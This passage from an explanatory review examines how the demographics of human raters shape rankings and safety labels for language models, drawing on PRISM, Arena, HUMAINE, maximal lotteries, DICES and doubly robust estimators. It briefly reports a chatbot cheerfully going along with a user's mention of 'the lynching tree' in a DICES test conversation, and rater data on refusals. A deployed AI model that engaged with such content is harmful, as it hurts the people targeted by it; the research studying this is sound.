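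The ranking of models changed with the raters' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven places among people born in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among people born in Africa. These shifts are weaker evidence of regional taste than they look, because the samples were small. Only 60 participants were born in the group labelled Asia, and they compared a typical pair of models only about eight times. A random sample of 100 people compared a pair about 14 times, and an even split over 14 comparisons is compatible with a true win rate from about 25% to 75%. The ranking method reduces this uncertainty by combining results from many pairs, but Kirk and colleagues found that with 100 random participants the top ten models were still nearly impossible to separate. The regional samples were also narrow,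 with about 77% of the African participants born in South Africa and 94% of the Middle Eastern ones born in Israel.

Models' performance also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. This complicates comparisons with other leaderboards. GPT-4 Turbo won 42% of its comparisons in PRISM and 59% in Chatbot Arena, while Zephyr won 50% in PRISM and 30% in the Arena. The raters differed, and Arena users also ask more about coding and other practical tasks. PRISM's participants also disliked refusals, which lowered a score by about nine points after allowing for length and formatting. A cautious model therefore loses more often when people ask about divisive subjects, regardless of who rates it.

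### Choosing one model for everyone

The third study comes closest to testing how a skewed pool of raters affects a product. Kirk and colleagues let each group choose among the 21 finished models, although training a model on each group's feedback would have been ideal. They drew a sample of raters, found the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and assigned it to everyone. Then they measured how much the whole population and groups within it liked that model, using either its average rating or how often people had picked it when they saw it. They repeated this for representative samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and for samples of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

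Small samples chose worse models, and in the American data, 100 men also made a worse choice than 100 representative people. "Worse" here means that for any target level of satisfaction, the representative samples were at least as likely to reach it.

More surprisingly, the samples of 100 white people did better for the US population as a whole than the representative samples did, while non-white people were worse off. To see how both can happen, suppose 70% of the population is white and there are two models.

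| | White people's rating | Other people's rating | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 72 | 64 | 69.6 |
| Model N | 70 | 68 | 69.4 |

Model M's average is only 0.2 points higher than N's, so a representative sample of 100 people will often choose N by chance. White raters prefer M by two points, so a sample of only white raters chooses M more reliably. Choosing M over N raises the population's average slightly but lowers the score by four points for everyone who isn't white. The average favors samples that agree with the majority, so a developer who checks only the average could conclude that leaving out minorities improved the product.

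But the finding is fragile. The "population" in this experiment was PRISM's own American sample, in which white people remained overrepresented even after the census correction, so their ratings had extra influence on the average. Each participant saw only about 14 of the 21 models. Groups differed in what they talked about as well as in what they liked, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the two. They got similar results in the British sample, which is somewhat reassuring, although that sample has the same weaknesses.

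The most popular model in the American sample was chosen 45% of the time when it appeared, usually against three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model should not be expected to satisfy everyone, which is fair. But 45% is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four, and a model can be the first choice of fewer than half of people while still beating each rival in a one-to-one comparison. The figure therefore shows that tastes vary, but not that most people would be unhappy with the winner.

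### How well demographics predict preferences

If preferences vary mostly between individuals and hardly at all between demographic groups, a skewed pool does less damage than the ratios suggest, and weighting by demographics also corrects less. Several recent papers suggest that this is the case.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's ratings in six datasets, including PRISM. They compared its errors on new people with and without information about those people. Demographics helped considerably with a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. In the other five datasets, the gains were small and mostly not significant. Examples of a person's earlier ratings helped much more reliably than demographics in the four larger datasets. PRISM was one of the two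 smaller ones, with about 8,000 choices in the analysis, and its results were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

Sorensen and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each person's values from their ratings, then grouped people by those descriptions. These groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Effect modifiers therefore seem to exist, but age, gender and ethnicity may be poor proxies for them. This makes weighting difficult, because censuses record people's ages but not values such as wanting an AI to be blunt.

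Even individual tastes can be hard to detect in chat data. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model with one part shared by all raters and a personal adjustment for each. On PRISM and the Community Alignment dataset, the personal adjustments did not reliably improve predictions of choices the model had not seen. The method could find a strong, simple preference, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the team added an artificial one to the PRISM data. But it might miss a weak one, especially in PRISM, where the test set had a median of only 15 comparisons per person. In Community Alignment, even people with over 200 comparisons each showed no benefit.

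Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found consistent results in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up that brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants after two years. The participants only slightly preferred a model tuned to their own ratings over one tuned to everyone's.

People differ when they describe what they want from AI in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classified the 1,500 instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Some requests conflicted, with 131 people wanting the AI to seem human and 76 wanting it not to. Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it, such as expert consensus, a range of viewpoints, or facts that others find offensive.

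These requests were only modestly linked to demographics. Men were about 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a friendly or caring AI, people with postgraduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to do so. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis exploratory, and two people who classified the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People also tend to answer with what comes to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* similarly reports wide variation in preferences within each of the five countries it studied.

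Together, these papers give good reason not to infer a rater's opinions from their age or nationality, but weaker reason to ignore the mix of raters. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 54% of one group prefers answer X, compared with 46% of the other. Knowing someone's group lets you guess their choice correctly 54% of the time instead of 50%, and group membership explains less than 1% of the variation. Yet whether X wins depends on which group supplies more of the raters. One such choice matters little, because either answer pleases about half of the people. But a developer makes many such choices, and the effect could add up if they consistently favor the same group. On political questions, where demographics predict preferences much better, a single choice can matter.

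A more basic limit is that all of this evidence comes from people in the participant pool. Even if demographics predict little among fluent English speakers who take online studies for money, that doesn't show how those people differ from a Hindi speaker who uses a chatbot on a phone.

Tests on people whose real ratings are known suggest that language models are poor substitutes for missing raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) asked five open models how a person with certain characteristics would rate texts for toxicity, politeness and other qualities. Where such descriptions helped at all, one to three characteristics usually worked best, and listing every known characteristic reduced agreement with real people. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no description. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each returning participant using that person's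 PRISM profile. It reproduced the overall order of the four models in the experiment, but it predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own repeated judgements did, and it brought up different topics. PRISM has no ratings from residents of India, so a developer would have to recruit some raters there to check a simulation of them.

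## HUMAINE: adjusting model rankings to census data

PRISM's researchers could describe their raters because they paid 1,500 people and surveyed them first. The best-known ranking of language models, Chatbot Arena, relies on volunteers instead. Researchers at UC Berkeley opened it in 2023 as a free website where visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. According to Arena's *$100M in eight months*, visitors have cast over 82 million votes, and the site has more than 10 million visitors a month.

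Outsiders know little about these voters. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 90,000 users in the first nine months and expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, likewise describes the users as researchers, engineers and early adopters. Maths and coding made up 21% of the site's English-language votes, but their share of ChatGPT conversations was lower, falling from 12% to 5% between 2024 and 2025. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, students and "everyday users" also take part, but the site doesn't connect votes to personal information and lets people vote as often as they like.

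Researchers can still correct for the topics of prompts. Caoui reweighted prompts to match the topics people raise with ChatGPT, which fixes the excess of coding questions. Coders remain overrepresented, however, because they also ask about other topics. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies change over time, using 1.26 million votes between models that had not changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and by slightly more among people who kept voting, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Chen and colleagues followed voters through a code derived from their network address, which shows whether the same address voted twice but not the voter's age. The data that the site released in 2025 don't link a user's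 sessions.

So nobody outside the company can calculate a participation-to-prevalence ratio for older voters. A rival leaderboard shows how useful a few facts about users would be. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the age and education of its registered users, who also choose for themselves whether to vote. Only 7.4% are 55 or over, compared with roughly a quarter of the world's adults, a ratio of about 0.3, and 89% have a college degree. That pool is badly skewed, but an analyst could at least give its older users more weight. (Better records would not fix everything. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe distortions of Arena's rankings that come from the platform and the model providers, whoever votes.)

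### Recruiting the voters

Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's participants, built HUMAINE to keep the side-by-side vote while controlling who votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, the paper that introduced it, reports on 23,404 people in the US and the UK who compared 28 models. Prolific recruited for 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

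Participants chose their own topic and had to exchange at least three turns with the models. Each message went to both models at once. The median conversation lasted six turns, while Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 1.3 on Chatbot Arena. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four specific qualities such as communication style.

Each stratum had its own tournament, and software chose the pairs of models whose result was hardest to predict. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could enter three tournaments and be paid for each. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so small groups had far more data than they would in a proportional sample. As with any deliberate over-recruitment, the analysis then has to reduce the weight of those groups to match their share of the population.

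### From votes to an adjusted ranking

The analysis pools all the votes in one hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for skills that vary between groups of raters.

Each language model *i* has a baseline skill θ_i. It also has an adjustment *u* for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. The advantage of model *i* over model *j* for a particular rater is

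$$
\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j), \qquad \Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}
$$

Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. The advantage then gives the chance of each outcome:

$$
P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}
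$$

A larger ν means more ties.

Each stratum has about 2,000 comparisons spread over 28 models, so estimating every adjustment separately would give noisy results. Partial pooling reduces the noise by shrinking each group's adjustment towards zero, especially when the group has little data. In a simplified version, the analyst keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + *s*²) of a group's observed difference, where τ is the typical size of real group differences and *s* is the standard error. If τ is 0.2, a difference with a standard error of 0.2 shrinks by half, while one with a standard error of 0.05 keeps 94% of its size. HUMAINE's analysis estimates τ from the votes, separately for age, ethnicity and politics. Partial pooling also makes a small group with truly unusual tastes look more ordinary than it is.

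The last step is post-stratification. Each model's adjusted skill is its baseline plus the average of its adjustments, weighted by the groups' shares of the population:

$$
\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{\text{axis}} \sum_{g} w_g\, u_{i,g}
$$

The outer sum runs over the three axes (age, ethnicity and politics), and *w_g* is the population share of group *g*.

In a made-up example that uses only age, and so has no √3, model M's baseline skill is 0.05 higher than model N's, and ν is 0.22.

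| | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age adjustment to M's advantage | +0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| M's total advantage | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| M wins | 61% | 47% | 34% |
| Tie | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| N wins | 30% | 43% | 56% |

Suppose 60% of a website's volunteers are under 35 and only 10% are 55 or over. M's average advantage among them is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.20, which gives M a lead of 54% to 36%. Now take a population where 30% are under 35, 30% are 35 to 54, and 40% are 55 or over. The oldest group clearly prefers N, so M's advantage falls to 0.02 and it leads by only 46% to 44%.

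Each model's leaderboard score is the sum of its expected points against the 27 other models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Because this method adds the adjustments together, it needs only the share of the population in each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. It doesn't need the number of people with each combination of these, which Cole and Stuart needed for the HIV trial. Neither country's census asks which party people support, so the political shares must come from another source, such as surveys.

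### Older and younger raters disagreed most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. That probability accounts for the limited number of votes, but not for how Prolific's members differ from everyone else.

Lower in the rankings, the order depended on who was voting. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The strata were of similar size, so chance should not have made age stand out. But participants chose their own topics, and older people may have asked about different things. If so, part of the age gap reflects how well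 the models handle different topics rather than what people like, a problem that PRISM's rankings share.

Ties also became more common with age, rising from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. This increase of under three points is weak evidence that older people can't tell models apart. On task performance alone, ties rose from 32% to 39%. On "trust, ethics and safety", 65% of comparisons across all ages were ties, probably because few everyday conversations test it. A developer would learn little about safety from these votes, even if the voters were representative.

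Adjusting for demographics need not change which model ranks first, because a model that most groups like will stay on top under almost any weights. The paper's results put Gemini 2.5 Pro first on all five measures, but its discussion section puts a DeepSeek model first on communication style. The paper doesn't show the ranking without the census adjustment, so it is unclear how many places the weights moved any model. The age weights may have had little effect, since recruiting similar numbers in each age band had already removed most of the imbalance that a volunteer site would have.

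Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update covering 51 models up to June 2026, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had slipped to about fifth, behind newer models. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgments. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models showed the reverse pattern.

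These findings are compatible, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two groups who preferred an answer at rates of 54% and 46%. Suppose eight models in the middle of a leaderboard have win rates spread evenly between 48% and 52%. If one group likes a model two points more than average, the model climbs three or four places in that group's ranking. A shift of 2.8 places can therefore correspond to a very small difference in satisfaction, which is a reason not to read too much into rank shifts. The 1% figure is also limited, because it concerns matters such as how much people write in their comments, not which model they pick.

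Prolific found much larger differences between styles of judging. Some people vote for a model that seems better at everything, for example, while others let one quality decide. A model's share of wins could differ by 25 to 40 points between these styles. But Prolific works out the style from the vote itself, so it can't recruit people by style or weight the results to match a population's mix of styles. The company is now surveying participants' psychology and attitudes to look for traits it could measure beforehand.

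### What the census weights leave out

HUMAINE recruited all its participants through Prolific, so, as with PRISM, weighting can't supply the views of people who would never join a website for paid studies. It also put everyone aged 55 or over in a single band, so people in their late fifties can stand in for people in their eighties. The strata did not include gender, education or income, and the results cover only two rich, mainly English-speaking countries.

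The additive adjustments are another simplification, because they assume that being over 55 shifts preferences by the same amount for Black and white Americans. The paper tests this by comparing tie rates. Particular combinations of age and ethnicity accounted for 41% of the variation in tie rates among Americans, but the largest effect of combining any two traits in the US was two percentage points. Chance could produce effects of that size, since a tie rate of 10% measured on 170 comparisons, the size of the smallest American cell, has a standard error of 2.3 points. The largest British effect, 8.5 points, came from combinations of politics and ethnicity, and one of those cells, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations.

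The test also measures only how often people declared ties, so it could miss distinctive favorites among older Black Americans if they didn't declare more ties. The additive assumption therefore remains mostly untested. There may not be enough data to replace it, because nearly half of the cells had fewer than 100 observations when all three traits were combined.

The paper's three authors also have a conflict of interest because they work for Prolific, which sells access to participants. They criticise Arena for its self-selected, anonymous users and present recruited ones as the remedy, while Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard to AI labs. This doesn't make the findings wrong. Prolific has released the votes, though not the conversations, and its later report that demographics explain so little is unlikely to help it sell demographic samples.

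### When no single model suits every group

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, an outside team (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed HUMAINE's released votes and Arena data without giving each model a single skill score. Such scores force models into one order, but a majority can prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1.

A maximal lottery handles such cycles by assigning each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it has probability 1. In an even three-way cycle, each model has probability one third.

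Khalaf and colleagues show with an invented example that this method can be very sensitive to the mix of voters. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%. If 51% of voters are English speakers, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and gets 100% of the lottery's probability. If that share falls to 49%, the vote between models 1 and 3 moves by only about one percentage point, but model 3 now narrowly beats model 1, which creates a cycle. The lottery then gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%.

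Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximizes the worst-case result over a range of possible population mixes. At the extreme, it protects each group as if that group were the whole population. In the example, it gives model 1 two-thirds of the probability and model 2 one-third. Choosing model 1 alone would leave Spanish speakers with a 20% win rate against model 3. The robust lottery raises the worst result for either group to 40%, but it lowers the worst result for English speakers from 50% to 40%.

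On Arena's 2025 data, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models. Khalaf and colleagues grouped voters by the language of their prompts because it was the only group label available. For the five most disputed pairs of models, if two language groups were drawn at random in proportion to their votes, there was a 42% to 47% chance that they favored opposite models.

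Those rates are weak evidence of cultural differences in taste. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 votes on English prompts, 17 on Polish, 10 on Russian and 5 on Chinese. With so few votes, one of two evenly matched models will often appear to win in some languages and lose in others by chance. Khalaf and colleagues also picked out these pairs as the most extreme of about 250. And a model may lose on Polish prompts because it writes poor Polish, which Polish speakers everywhere would dislike.

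HUMAINE's data are better suited to the question because they describe the raters. Khalaf and colleagues grouped them by ethnicity and by politics. As on Arena, the robust lottery improved results for the worst-served groups, including on votes not used to fit it, but modestly worsened results for the best-served. They did not group raters by age, the trait on which HUMAINE had found the most disagreement, so their analysis may understate how much a single choice of model disadvantages some users.

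Post-stratification gives a group making up 2% of the population 2% of the weight, while the most cautious robust lottery protects that group as much as one making up 60%. Better census data can't show which is fairer. Both methods need enough votes from the group to estimate its preferences.

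## DICES: estimating safety ratings for people who were not asked

Raters for DICES, a safety dataset built mainly by Google researchers, judged the same conversations, so differences in topic cannot explain differences between groups, though they might in PRISM and HUMAINE. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of ratings, both of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer.

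DICES-990 contains 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from a pool of 173 in the US and India. For DICES-350, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. Most projects of this kind collect three to five ratings per item. The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering subjects such as harm, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

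Aroyo and colleagues later removed 19 of the 123 raters, leaving 104. They had aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. White people therefore make up 24% of the raters but about 60% of Americans, a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.4. This imbalance is deliberate, as it was in HUMAINE.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe where the majority had said safe, and only 4% safe where the majority had said unsafe. A developer that replaced expert labels with the majority view of a diverse crowd would therefore relax its safety policy on almost a third of these conversations, so a broader pool of raters does not necessarily make a model more cautious.

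### Which groups disagreed

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters (59%) called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. Post-stratification, which reweights the ratings to match a population's makeup, would lower the 59% to 48% for a population that is 60% White, 12% Black and 28% from other groups.

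So census weights would remove the majority for "unsafe" by giving more weight to the group that objected least. That calculation is right for a developer who wants to know how many Americans would object, but wrong for one who wants to know whether the reply would hurt the people it is most likely to hurt.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for group differences across all 350 conversations. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), then divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with raters outside the group. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group has a shared view of its own. To check whether the ratio could have arisen by chance, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated it.

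| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender mattered on its own, and among the ethnic groups only Latino raters stood out. All five ratios in the table were significant at the 5% level, but only the ratio for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with less than two to one for all raters. Only nine raters were White men, who make up roughly 30% of the US population, so each would get a weight of about 3.5 in a national estimate.

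The low ratio for Asian women may reflect a category that is too broad. Homan and colleagues pooled both DICES sets and found that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. An analyst who weights by "Asian" would average these two groups, so the result would depend on how many of each the dataset happened to include.

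Other findings about combined groups are less certain. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education had about three times White raters' odds of calling content unsafe, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the dataset has only ten Indigenous raters of any education level. Allowing ethnicity to interact with other traits raised the share of variation explained by the measured factors from 28.1% to 29.7%. Those factors include the phase of data collection as well as demographics.

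The age results are best set aside because they are reported inconsistently. Homan and colleagues say in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe". The two DICES-350 papers also give different age counts for the same 104 raters. Aroyo and colleagues count 49 in the youngest band and 27 in the oldest, while Prabhakaran and colleagues' table lists 34 and 42.

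### An estimator that needs only one good model

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying the transport methods of clinical trials to AI ratings. It distinguishes between a source (the raters and conversations for which ratings exist) and a target (the raters and conversations a developer cares about). The source might be young crowdworkers judging provocative test prompts, and the target might be older patients using a health chatbot.

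Two things can then go wrong. The mix of raters or conversations can differ between source and target, which is called covariate shift, and some source ratings can be missing because of dropout.

Let *Z* stand for a rater's traits and the content of the conversation together, *Y* for the human rating, and *C* for completion (1 if the rating exists, 0 if not). *Ŷ* is a persona rating, which comes from a language model that has instructions to answer as a person with the rater's gender, race, age and education. With *N_s* source pairs of rater and conversation and *N_t* target pairs, the doubly robust estimate of the average target rating is

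$$
\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu(Z_i,\hat Y_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha_j\,\big[\,Y_j-\hat\mu(Z_j,\hat Y_j)\,\big],
\qquad \hat\alpha_j = C_j\,\frac{\hat\omega(Z_j)}{\hat\pi(Z_j)}
$$

The first term is standardisation. An outcome model, μ̂, predicts a human rating for every pair in the target, and the analyst averages the predictions. The second term corrects that average by adding a weighted average of the model's errors on the ratings people actually gave. The weights depend on ω̂, which is how much more common that kind of pair is in the target than in the source, and π̂, which is the chance that such a rating gets completed.

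The persona rating is only an extra input to the outcome model. It improves the predictions if it tracks human ratings well. Otherwise, the model can learn to give it little weight, and the second term corrects the remaining error.

### The estimator with 100 raters

Suppose a developer invites 100 raters to judge one conversation, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and half of group B drops out. The target population is half A and half B. If everyone in it were asked, 30% of group A and 70% of group B would call the conversation unsafe, so the true rate is 50%. The outcome model predicts group A's rate correctly but badly underestimates group B's.

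| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 80 | 20 |
| Completed | 80 | 10 |
| Said "unsafe" | 24 | 7 |
| Weight for covariate shift (ω) | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 | 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 |
| Chance of completing (π) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Combined weight (α) | 0.625 | 5 |
| Model's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| "Unsafe" ratings minus prediction | 24 − 24 = 0 | 7 − 4 = 3 |

The plain average is 31 out of 90, or 34%. The outcome model alone gives half of 30% plus half of 40%, or 35%. The second term adds (0.625 × 0 + 5 × 3) / 100 = 15 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 50%.

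If the outcome model is right about both groups but the weights are wrong, the estimate is again 50%, because the misses add up to zero within each group whatever the weights are. If both are wrong, some error remains. An analyst who used the poor outcome model and also forgot about dropout would give group B a weight of 2.5 instead of 5, and would get 42.5%. The outcome model's 15-point error shrinks only by half, because the weight is half of what it should be. In general, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

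The correct answer of 50% is also imprecise, because it depends on ten people with a weight of 5 each. Its 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%.

Estimating α̂ is the hard part when *Z* includes the text of a conversation, since dividing one uncertain estimate by another can produce wild weights. Guerdan and colleagues therefore also estimate the ratio β = ω/π directly, as the function that minimises

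$$
E_s\big[C\,\beta(Z)^2\big]-2\,E_t\big[\beta(Z)\big]
$$

where *E_s* and *E_t* are averages over the source and the target. In the example this is 0.8β_A² + 0.1β_B² − β_A − β_B, which is smallest when β_A is 0.625 and β_B is 5, the same weights as before. This "Riesz" version needs no separate estimate of π. In both versions, the analyst splits the source data into five parts and fits the models for each part on the other four, so that no model gets credit for memorising the ratings it has to predict.

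### Results on simulated gaps

To test an estimator, researchers need to know the true answer, so Guerdan and colleagues created the gaps themselves. For DICES, they took 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. The source contained conversations with one type of harm, and the target contained ones with several. They also shifted the mix of raters towards the census's and hid some ratings to imitate dropout. For PRISM, the source was conversations on controversial topics and the target was unguided ones. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5 rather than from people.

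The table gives average errors, on a scale of 1 to 100 for PRISM and 1 to 4 for DICES. Coverage is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true answer, so it should be 95%. RePPI is an earlier method that combines human and model ratings but assumes that source and target are alike.

| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
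| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, separate weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The Riesz version did best on both datasets. Its DICES intervals were nearly twice as wide as RePPI's, which explains some of its better coverage, but its average error was half as large. Even so, an interval with 86% coverage misses the true value almost three times as often as it should. Guerdan and colleagues also chose their models' settings partly to improve coverage, which a developer who doesn't know the true answer could not do.

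Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both datasets, with a 25-point error on PRISM. A likely cause of that error is that this version divides by the number of raters instead of by the sum of the weights. If the true average were 75 and the weights added up to a third less than they should, that alone would produce a 25-point error. Similarly, in the example with 100 raters, an analyst who forgets about dropout and divides by 100 gets 32.5%, which is further from the truth than the plain average, while dividing by the sum of the weights gives 43%. The PRISM result therefore probably reflects badly estimated weights more than a problem with weighting in general.

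The experiment mostly shows that the estimator can carry ratings from one kind of conversation to another, and is weaker evidence that it can do so between groups of people, even though the method is meant to account for missing people. Guerdan and colleagues note that differences in content contributed more to the DICES shift than differences in raters did. The 1-to-4 scale also differs from the one DICES raters used, which was yes, no or unsure.

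### When dropout depends on the answer

The estimator can correct for dropout only if, among similar raters judging similar content, those who drop out would have given the same ratings as those who stay. PRISM lost 104 of its 1,500 participants (6.9%) between the opening survey and the ratings, and DICES-350 lost 19 of 123 raters (15.4%). Guerdan and colleagues attribute the DICES exclusions to failed attention checks, but Aroyo and colleagues describe removing people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

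Aroyo and colleagues' counts before and after the removal show that they excluded 14 of 61 men (23%) but 5 of 62 women (8%), and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. So large a gap between men and women would rarely arise by chance, though finding one such gap is less surprising when several groups are compared.

The removed raters may also have judged differently from those who stayed, because Homan and colleagues report that raters were also flagged for disagreeing with others unusually often. The researchers then checked each flagged person's answers by hand, which probably spared some honest dissenters. But if disagreement raises the chance of removal, dropout depends on the rating itself, and weighting by age, gender or ethnicity can't correct for that. The simulated DICES dropout didn't test this problem, because it depended on how well raters said they had understood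 the task. DICES kept the removed raters' answers, so analysts can at least check whether restoring them changes a result.

### Do people with the same traits rate alike?

The estimator also needs the exchangeability assumption from the HIV trials, which Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift". Their experiments could not test whether it holds for raters. In the DICES test, source and target ratings came from the same pool of people, so White DICES raters over 45 represented all White Americans over 45. In the PRISM test, GPT-5 had no information about raters beyond the traits in its prompt.

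Evidence from other datasets suggests that the usual demographic traits leave much of the difference between raters unexplained. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched over 1,000 papers and found only eight safety datasets, including DICES-990 and PRISM, that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. For each dataset, they modelled how much raters differed in overall strictness and how much of that variation was explained by age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. Across the datasets, these traits explained an average of about 5% of the variation.

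This matches the findings on preferences in PRISM and HUMAINE. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of eight datasets that reached a similar conclusion even with income, politics and education included. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) adds that some studies reporting gains from demographics never checked whether knowing which individual gave each rating would have done as well. Balanced recruitment also doesn't make people agree. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.24 in DIVE, a later dataset of AI-generated images that spread its raters evenly over 30 demographic groups.

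This doesn't refute the assumption, though. Strict and lenient people can exist in every group without causing bias, as long as each type is as common among the group's raters as among its members in the target population. The unexplained 95% leaves plenty of room for a hidden difference but doesn't show that one exists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake, the ecological fallacy of treating a group's average as a description of each member. Persona prompts can easily lead to this mistake, though estimating averages need not.

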